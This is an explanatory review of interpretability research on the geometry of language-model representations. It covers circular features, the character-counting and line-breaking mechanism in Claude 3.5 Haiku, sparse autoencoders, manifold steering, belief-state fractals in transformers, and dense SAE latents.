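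Modular multiplication shows that finding a short algorithm can depend on knowing the right description. Networks learn this task too, but an ordinary Fourier transform of their weights shows many frequencies instead of a few, and earlier work suggested that they use a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was the wrong transform. If the fixed number is prime, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. With 7 as the fixed number and 3 as the base, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so their product is 3⁴, which leaves a remainder of 4. Once the numbers are ordered by their exponents, a few frequencies are enough again, and the network turns out to be adding on a circle. Someone who didn't know about discrete logarithms could have studied the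 same weights for a long time and reasonably concluded that the computation had no parts.

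## Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku: explanation by geometry

A large language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. These models also represent some quantities as points on circles, although nobody trained them specifically for modular addition. The circles don't fit the common view that each concept has its own direction, unless a circle is really a pair of simpler variables.

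### A circle that does not split

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for this. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes so that it becomes either two independent variables or two variables that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent, in which case p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Dog breeds might never occur together, if each has its own direction and a text mentions one at a time. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

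Some circles are reducible. Suppose a network spaces the four seasons evenly around a circle, and all four are equally common. If we turn the axes so that the seasons lie at (±0.71, ±0.71), the two coordinates are independent, so the circle is reducible. We can't split a circle of the seven days of the week this way, because independent coordinates would put the days on a complete grid of rows and columns, and seven points can only form such a grid as a single row.

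Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close a feature comes to splitting. The separability index tests for independence. It is the mutual information between the two coordinates, or how many bits of information knowing one gives about the other, at the rotation that minimizes it. The mixture index tests for variables that don't occur together. It is the largest share of points that fits within a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

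To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions from a large dictionary. They grouped directions that point in similar ways and examined the activity within each group. In GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, the activity in one group formed a circle with the weekdays in order. This group had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. On the two measures combined, the weekdays ranked 9th out of 1,000 groups, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

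These scores describe the shape of the activity but don't show whether the network uses it. To test that, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the starting day to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of that token's activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also moved the state to points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

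GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about what guessing would give. So a circle in the activations does not prove that a network can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that they found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret.

### When to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed a longer computation through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Many texts have lines of a fixed maximum width, and to continue such a text, a model must predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit on the line.

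This is harder than it looks, because a model receives each token as a number that doesn't indicate the token's length. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the right prediction is a newline. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46.

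Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve in six dimensions

After the model's first layers, position along a single direction accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. The count could still follow a curve, just as height identifies each step of a spiral staircase even though the staircase turns.

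Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within them the counts lay in order along a twisting curve. They had first noticed the count through ten features in a dictionary of ten million, which was learned by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. For most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

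A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the activations stay about the same size. With 150 counts on a straight line, either neighbouring counts are too close to tell apart or the largest activations are very large, which causes trouble because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations. Giving every count its own dimension would use up too much of the space.

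Two interventions show that the model uses these dimensions. Removing them from an early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. The more precise test replaced the average activation for 42 characters, μ₄₂, with the average for some other count c:

a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

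### Turning one curve against another

The model represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve, which appears on the newline tokens. Attention heads compare the two curves. A head transforms the state at the current token into a query and the states at earlier tokens into keys, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query.

We can see how this works with two circles. Put the count i at an angle of 2i degrees and the width k at 2k degrees. The match between them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the line is exactly full. A useful warning has to come earlier, so let the head turn the count forward by 16 degrees:

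match = cos(2(k − i − 8)°)

The match is now highest when eight characters remain. This happens at 42 characters out of 50 and at 92 out of 100, so one head works for every width. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and it would get the same product for 42 characters out of 50 as for 30 out of 70, although only the first line is nearly full.

Haiku's curves behave similarly. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to find the directions that best predict each count and each width. Before the head acts, the cosine between matching directions is at most about 0.25. After the head's weights transform them, it is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. This evidence comes from the weights, so the explanation follows from the model's structure and not only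 from a correlation in its activity.

A single head of this kind can give the same or nearly the same output for different counts. In the toy version, a head whose match is highest at 11 remaining characters gives 0.978 at both 5 and 17. A second head whose match is highest at 5 gives 1 at 5 and 0.914 at 17, so the two outputs together distinguish the cases. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of Haiku's heads also gives similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters, and that other heads with different offsets distinguish them. The sum of the heads' outputs forms a curve for the remaining space, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variation. Changing the state within those two dimensions also changed whether the model broke the line.

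Late in the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. It can then read the difference between them along one direction, and only has to check whether that difference is above or below a threshold. For "aluminum", the length is 9 and the remaining space is 8, so the line should break.

Gurnee and colleagues derived a flat boundary from the average activations and tested it on real text. It separated places that needed a newline from places that didn't with an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen place that needed a newline scores higher than a randomly chosen place that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the error occurs because the model can mispredict the next word. The researchers also think they missed something about words made of several tokens.

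### Several heads, one count

The model computes the character count mainly by adding the outputs of five attention heads in the first layer. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved.

At the start of a line, each of these heads attends to the previous newline. After a certain number of tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens instead. The attention left on the newline therefore roughly measures how many tokens the line contains. The head's output converts this into characters at about four per token, with a correction for unusually short or long tokens. One head, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens, and during that time its output favours counts of 5 to 20. After that, its output favours a count of about 40, or less if the recent tokens are short.

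A single head's output predicts the count poorly, but the five heads together predict it with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Adding heads from the second layer, for a total of eleven, raises this to 0.97. We can state each head's contribution without describing the others, so the computation is distributed but not holistic.

### Making the model miscount

A good test of this account is to use it to make the model fail in a new way. Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to code, some of these heads attend to @@ instead of the previous newline. This makes sense because @@ marks a place where a new count may need to begin.

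They inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to @@ as well as to the newline, and the model, which had given the line break a probability of 0.79, no longer predicted it reliably. When they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, it tended to judge a line containing @@ by the text after @@.

Any nonsense might have had this effect, so the researchers also tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most pairs made the newline somewhat less probable but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly pairs that occur in code or as separators, disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. This is better evidence than another successful ablation would have been, because without knowing how the heads work, nobody would have expected @@ to lengthen a line. After finding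 one head that compares count and width, the researchers also used the theory to predict, correctly, that there must be others.

### Features or curves

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same computation in two ways:

| Step | As a list of features | As geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | Ten features, each active over a range of counts | A position on a curve in six dimensions |
| Comparison with the line width | Many links between count features and width features | One curve turned against another |
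| Remaining space | Features active at different distances from the line's end | A position on a curve in two dimensions |
| Whether to break | A late feature that depends on the remaining space and the planned word | A flat boundary between two perpendicular quantities |

They regard both the feature description and the geometrical one as true, apart from small reconstruction errors, but the geometrical one is shorter. If there were ten width features alongside the ten count features, the feature description would need up to a hundred links between them for each head, whereas the geometrical description mainly needs the head's offset. They call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax".

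The researchers still needed the features. They had started without them and made little progress, because they didn't know that the count and the width were separate variables or that the width appeared only on newlines. Learning a dictionary of features doesn't require knowing such things in advance, while fitting a curve takes a lot of time and requires a variable the researcher already knows how to measure. The researchers had no geometrical description of the steps that concern meaning, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word.

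A defender of separability can accept the geometry too, but has to give up the idea that a part must be a single direction. The count, the width, the remaining space and the length of the next word are all parts, because changing each one has a specific effect. But the list of parts is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or what it does when the width varies or when several next words of different lengths are plausible.

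### Whether sparse autoencoders break curves apart

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, makes a stronger complaint about features. It argues that sparse autoencoders "shatter" curves into many small pieces that seem unrelated. Its main example is a curve for words that rhyme, to varying degrees, with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" lie at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" at the other end. The sparse autoencoder needs 23 features to reproduce this curve. Their automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, right triangles and the closing tags of web pages. Someone who read these labels one by one would be unlikely to think of rhyme.

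The example doesn't show that the features lose the curve, since together they reconstruct it. The labels may also be part of the problem. Goodfire chose the example and is developing rival methods, so it has an interest in making the existing ones look inadequate.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), many of them at Goodfire, reach a more careful conclusion. They distinguish compact capture, in which the same few features cover the whole curve and act as its coordinates, from shattering, in which each feature covers its own small stretch. In real language models they mostly find a mixture they call dilution, in which many features cover overlapping stretches of different sizes and some are redundant. They can often recover a curve by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, but they warn that this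 is unreliable when features respond to several things. They also admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* therefore concludes that they can, with qualifications. The character count is a favourable case. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same count features in dictionaries of three sizes, which is evidence against the worry that a larger dictionary would cut the curve into finer pieces. But some of their features covered the same counts and differed only in the line widths at which they were most active.

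### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a fixed direction to the activations may move them to a point they never naturally reach. On a perfect circle of weekdays, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre, like some of the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm. The midpoint along the curve is between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Goodfire illustrates the difference with a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The network represents each position of the car as a point on a curve. When the experimenters moved the network's state along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved the state in a straight line, the image became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place.

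Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the same idea in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and fitted one curve to its activations and another to the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The table gives the correlation between the answers' distances in activation space and their distances along the curve of output probabilities.

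| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance in activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the activation curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Straight-line steering made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, some of the words predicted on the path from Monday to Friday were not days. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched, without using the activation curve, for changes to the activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The changes they found traced nearly the same shape as the activation curve.

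This agreement in both directions is good evidence that the shape matters to the output. But it is less surprising than it sounds, because most of the activations came from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where the answer is nearly ready. A series of short straight steps from each day to the next would also stay close to states that the network normally visits, so the results support keeping to such states more clearly than they support any particular smooth curve.

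### The counting curve in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so they have to look for the counting curve in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a search for it using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how well a linear readout of the best layer predicts the count.

| Model | Best layer | R² | Variation in three dimensions |
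|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In most of these models, the counts lie in order along a smooth curve, as in Haiku. Features from existing sparse autoencoders reproduce this curve well in Llama and Gemma 2, and many of these features are active over a limited range of counts. T-Tech also found that the features' automatic labels often omit position, which suggests that some of what Goodfire calls shattering is due to poor labels.

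The results differ from Anthropic's in other ways. The count is clearest in later layers, its R² is lower than the 0.985 reported for Haiku, and three dimensions usually capture most of the variation, compared with six in Haiku. The choice of text may explain some of these differences. Every line was wrapped at 150 characters, so the count and the remaining space carry the same information, and a probe can't separate them. In Llama, the curve makes about one full turn every 155 characters, close to the line width. Testing texts of several widths would show whether the model always counts this way or whether the result depends on the width used in the test.

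Larger models don't always predict newlines better. GPT-2 XL predicts only 19.7% of them correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410m predicts 63.8%, and T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from the training text. The count appears slightly more clearly in Pythia 160m than in Pythia 410m, as measured by R², but Pythia 160m predicts only 36.1% of newlines, so a model may represent the count and still use it poorly.

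T-Tech stresses that its probes show correlation, not causation. Its study supports the claim that language models represent the count on a curve, but it does not test whether attention heads rotate that curve relative to another. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) mentions a disagreement with Anthropic, but it is an unfinished draft with no stated result. The evidence for the full mechanism, from counting to the decision to break the line, still comes only from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

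## Tracking hidden states: a geometry derived before the network is examined

Anthropic's researchers found the counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku before they worked out why a curve would suit the task. Other researchers first calculate from the training data alone what shape a good predictor's states should form, then train a network and check whether its states form that shape.

This order usually gives stronger evidence. Someone who looks for structure afterwards can choose among many layers, projections and groups of features, and with enough choices, something will look like a circle. Calculating the shape in advance removes most of those choices, and if the shape is intricate, a match is unlikely to be luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses the name predictivism for the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the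 theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. Philosophers still argue about whether and why that is true.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process moves at random between states that an observer cannot see and emits a visible symbol at each step. Suppose there are two hidden states. State 1 emits A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and state 2 does the reverse. After each symbol, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.8. The table gives the probability of each combination of symbol and next state.

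| Present state | A, then state 1 | A, then state 2 | B, then state 1 | B, then state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

An ideal observer knows this table but sees only the symbols. The probabilities that the observer assigns to the hidden states are called the belief state, η. After a symbol x, the observer multiplies η by the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, which consists of that symbol's two columns, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

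η_new = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Start from even odds, (0.5, 0.5), and let the first symbol be A. Multiplying gives

(0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04, 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.16) = (0.34, 0.16)

The total, 0.5, is the probability the observer had given to an A. Dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.68, 0.32). If B comes next, the same steps give (0.16, 0.232), with a total of 0.392, and so a belief of (0.41, 0.59). B followed by A would instead give (0.59, 0.41), because the more recent symbol counts for more.

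From this start, the probability of state 1 is between 0.54 and 0.75 after an A, and between 0.25 and 0.46 after a B. After two or more symbols, the upper range also has a gap, from about 0.66 to 0.69, between histories ending in BA and those ending in AA. As the histories get longer, every range keeps splitting this way, and the possible beliefs approach a fractal, a set made of smaller and smaller distorted copies of itself. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the fractal lies inside the triangle.

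The belief contains all the information from past symbols that helps predict later ones, which can be more than the odds for the next symbol. For example, suppose a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a digit chosen at random from 0 and 1. Someone who joins partway through and sees 01 knows that the random digit is next. Someone who sees 10 can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both give the next digit even odds, but the person who saw 01 is certain that the digit after it will be 0, while the person who saw 10 thinks it will probably be 1.

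### A fractal in a small transformer

This line of work began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 activations per position in each layer, to predict the next symbol of a process called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols, one for each state, and it mostly stays in its current state and emits that state's symbol. The theory predicts that the beliefs form a fractal.

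They then ran every possible input through the network and fitted a linear map from the 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief. In the plane defined by this map, the activations formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A regression with 64 input variables can fit many patterns by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Shai, Marzen and colleagues repeated the fit at several stages of training and saw the fractal emerge gradually. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but broke its link to the histories. The fit then put all the points near the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as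 well on the other 80%.

Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because a network that stored only the odds for the next symbol would show the same fractal. Those odds determine the belief through a linear map. The researchers therefore tried a second process, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but distances between next-bit odds with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore distinguishes histories that give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for later ones. However, the fit worked only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers, which also gives the regression more inputs.

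The result was not inevitable, because someone had already set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved this second task without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that the network represents the beliefs, and did not test whether it updates them by the rule above.

### How attention changes the update

The exact rule processes the symbols in order, because each belief depends on the one before. An attention step takes in all the earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the best update attention can make under this constraint. This update starts from the belief held before seeing any symbols and adds a correction for each symbol, calculated as if that symbol were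 the only one.

In our two-state process, an A that has just appeared raises the probability of state 1 by 0.18, and this effect is multiplied by 0.6 at each later step. After two As, adding the separate corrections gives 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.108, or about 0.79, while the exact belief is 0.74. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.95, although the exact belief never exceeds 0.75. Over long histories, the sums fill the whole range from 0.05 to 0.95, while the exact beliefs have gaps between them.

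For Mess3, which has three hidden states, the corrected beliefs can form a fractal that differs from the one formed by the exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues found this intermediate fractal partway through the layer in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, attention to a symbol n places back should shrink as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, and it did. When x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol's effect alternates with distance between raising and lowering a probability. One head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did worse on these processes, while networks with two heads learned the predicted solution, in which the heads push in opposite directions. The rest of the layer then transforms the intermediate fractal into the exact one.

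The researchers had noticed the intermediate fractal and the fading attention before they derived the formula, so it explained those features after the fact. But the formula also implied relations between the attention pattern, the vectors for each symbol and the heads' outputs, and these mostly held. It fits best when symbols reveal the state moderately clearly, and there is no formula yet for the final bending.

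### One joint belief or several separate ones

Suppose two of our two-state processes run side by side. A joint belief gives a probability to each of the four combinations of states, which takes three numbers because the four probabilities sum to 1. If the processes are independent, two numbers are enough, one for each process. If the probabilities of state 1 are 0.68 and 0.41, the chance that both processes are in state 1 is 0.68 × 0.41, about 0.28. A network that stores the two beliefs separately has a factored representation.

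Whether the network has parts depends partly on whether its representation is factored or joint. A factored representation lets one change the belief about one process without changing the belief about the other, while a joint representation also requires deciding what happens to the correlation between them.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, prove that factoring loses nothing if, once the symbol is known, each factor's hidden state changes independently of the others. Beliefs that start out independent then remain independent. They trained transformers on five three-dimensional processes whose outputs were combined into one of 432 symbols, with no sign that each symbol had five components. A joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. The theory predicts that capturing 95% of the variation in the activations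 takes 135 dimensions if the representation is joint and 10 if it is factored. In the trained network, 11 were enough, and the factors lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. This network had only 120 activations per position, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. If a symbol fits what the observer believes about one factor, it is more likely to be genuine, and so it is better evidence about the other factors. The observer's beliefs about the factors therefore become correlated, and a factored representation discards those correlations. At every noise level, the networks still settled into about 10 dimensions first. With little noise they stayed there, but with more noise they slowly expanded into further dimensions and predicted better. So a network may begin by representing the factors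 separately and lose some of that separation as it improves.

Factors can also influence one another. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. A transformer trained on their joint behaviour represented its beliefs about each agent in a separate subspace, with an R² of at least 0.992. The paper also proves that any joint process of two variables can be described as two agents in feedback, so the existence of such a description is not informative by itself. The important questions are whether the description saves dimensions and whether the network uses it.

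They also found that coarse-graining the observations can destroy the separation. Suppose we see only whether our two processes emitted the same symbol. If we start with even odds on each process's state and see that the symbols match, we learn nothing about either process alone, but we learn that the two are probably in matching states. Separate beliefs about each process would not capture any of this information.

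### Whether the network uses the geometry

The main objection to all these fits is that a network need not use what a probe can read from it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They compared the plane found by ordinary regression with one found by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with one chosen directly for its effect on the output. For each plane, they measured how well it predicts the belief and how far the output was from the correct one after they moved the state to a new belief.

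| How they chose the plane | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after intervention | Angle to the plane chosen for its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The plane that shows the belief best has almost no effect on the output. Along each main direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

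weight = covariance with the belief / (variance of the activations + penalty)

Ordinary regression has no penalty, so a direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.098, so the second direction's weight is now about ten times the first's.

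This supports part of the original claim, because the network does use a plane that carries the belief. But the sharpest picture of the fractal comes from directions the network hardly uses. The weakness of Mess3 also limits the causal result, because any good predictor must have something in its final layer that determines the odds for the next symbol, and in this process those odds determine the belief.

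Ehrlich and colleagues provide better causal evidence that separate beliefs have separate effects. When they inserted a different belief about one agent, the output moved about 98% of the way towards the correct prediction for the altered beliefs. This kind of steering was not effective for some of the processes they tried.

### From synthetic symbols to language

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models on 40 hidden Markov processes that the models had not been trained on. Each model read sequences of 20,000 symbols, written as letters. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about the hidden state, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and process. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered more than the probabilities for the next symbol could explain.

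When the researchers changed the represented belief in the last third of the layers, the predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implies. Later layers sometimes undid changes made in earlier ones. The interventions also changed the odds for the next symbol, so it is still unclear whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. They had also chosen processes that the models predict well. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that in another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe read the belief well but interventions had no effect, even when they replaced the whole activation.

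These models process ordinary language, but the symbols were still artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) comes closer to natural text. Jerpelea had one language model write ordinary-looking text while steering it along one of eight directions, which changed according to a known process that moved around a ring. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the hidden variable with an R² of 0.49. A control trained on text in which the variable jumped between the eight directions at random reached 0.41, so most of this fit does not depend on knowing how the variable moves. The network's average activations for the eight directions are better evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea took these averages only from text before the variable first changed, so that traces of a neighbouring direction could not create a ring. Of the 2,520 possible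 orders around a circle, the true one fitted the averages best, while in the controls it ranked near the middle. The study did not test whether the network uses its belief about the variable.

Nobody knows the hidden process behind real text, so nobody can derive the shape in advance. *Stories in Space* (2026) reads and steers a language model's beliefs about the attributes of stories, such as sadness, but has no exact belief to compare them with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches language models for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. It warns that several features can produce such a shape by covering different ranges of one variable, even if the model holds no probabilities over hidden states. A joint belief about everything that matters in a text would also need far more dimensions than any model has. Factoring the belief could reduce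 that number enormously, but every experiment that shows networks doing this uses a process whose factors the researchers chose.

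## Directions active on almost every token in language models

Nobody has a list of the variables behind ordinary text, so researchers who study language models usually use sparse autoencoders to propose candidates. Sparse autoencoders are best suited to variables that matter only occasionally, such as a topic or a language. But some of the directions they find are active on a large share of tokens, and for some time it was unclear whether these directions belong to the model or are artifacts of the autoencoder.

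### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a state x into a much longer list of numbers f, called latents:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and training makes most latents zero at any given token. Each latent has a direction in activation space, and together these directions form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent and adds up the results:

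x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The second term is the sparsity penalty. A dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions can reproduce the same state in many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few latents. This makes sense if only a few of the things a model can represent are relevant to any one token.

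A quantity that always has a value doesn't fit this assumption. Suppose a single latent, with a direction of length 1 and activation f, reproduces a value v. The loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = v − λ/2. If λ is 0.4 and v is 2, the best activation is 1.8 and the loss is 0.76, nearly all of it from the penalty. Without the latent the loss would be 4, so the autoencoder keeps a latent for a value this large, even though the penalty applies on every token. But if v never exceeds 0.2, the latent stays at zero and the quantity ends up in the reconstruction error. So the autoencoder may miss a variable that is always present if its values are small.

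Gao and colleagues prefer a variant without the penalty that keeps only the k largest latents at each token, so an always-active latent takes up one of the k places. When they let 512 latents be active at once in GPT-2 small, many became dense, meaning active on a large share of tokens, and two of their quality measures got worse. Results like this suggested that density was a fault, and some researchers added further penalties to remove it.

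### Removing the dense directions and training again

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens, come from the model or from training the autoencoder. They used an autoencoder for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and removed the directions of its dense latents from the layer's activations. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

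Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations. This experiment can't show that the model uses it, because training would produce a latent for a direction with a large value on every token whether or not later layers use that direction.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because a latent's value can't be negative. If a quantity ranges from −3 to 3 around its average, one latent can represent the positive values and another, pointing the opposite way, the negative ones. A value of 2 sets the first latent to 2, and a value of −1.5 sets the second to 1.5. Together, the two latents give every token's position along a single line, although each is active on only some tokens.

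Sun and colleagues compare each latent with every other one. For each pair, they multiply the cosine between the encoder directions by the cosine between the decoder directions, and a latent's score is its highest product. Two latents whose encoder and decoder directions are both exactly opposite score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Latents active on more tokens also tended to score higher in GPT-2 and in a second type of autoencoder.

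### What the dense latents do

The table lists the main roles that Sun and colleagues identified.

| What the latents follow | Where they are common |
|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph | Before layer 10 |
| Distance from the start of the text | All layers |
| Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Which of the text's main ideas is current | Middle layers |
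| How uncertain the next-token prediction is | Last layers |
| The first letter of the next token | Last layer |

A model would always keep track of position because predicting a full stop requires information about how long the sentence has been going on. Earlier work found neurons in GPT-2 that track position in the text. The latents that track paragraphs are unaffected by line breaks inserted only for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraphs.

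The latents for uncertainty point in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. They act through a step that rescales the state to a standard size before the output. A large value along such a direction makes the state longer, so rescaling shrinks everything else more. Suppose only two tokens are likely, with scores of 2 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 88%. If the extra component doubles the length of the state before rescaling, the scores become 1 and 0, and the probability drops to 73%. When Sun and colleagues removed the strongest of these directions, the model's predictions became more certain, but the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed.

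The latents for a text's main ideas stand for different things in different texts. In one text, a pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had another language model judge which latent each continuation matched. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared the continuation with passages from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts. These directions may mark whichever idea is current rather than a fixed topic. Or they may have a general meaning that nobody has put into words, which Sun and colleagues say is difficult to rule out.

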